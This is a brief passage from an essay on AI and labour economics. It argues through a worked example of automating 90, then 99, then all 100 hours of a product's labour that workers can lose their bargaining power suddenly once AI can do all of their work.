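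The best reason for keeping the human-level threshold is that workers can lose their bargaining power quite suddenly when AI becomes able to do all of their work, even if its abilities rise as gradually as Mertens and colleagues found. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human labor, and AI takes over 90 of them at almost no cost. Each worker can then produce ten times as much, and nobody can finish the product without them. If AI takes over 99 hours, each worker can produce 100 times as much, and the last hour may be very well paid. Once AI can do that hour too, the employer no longer needs workers and has no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost.
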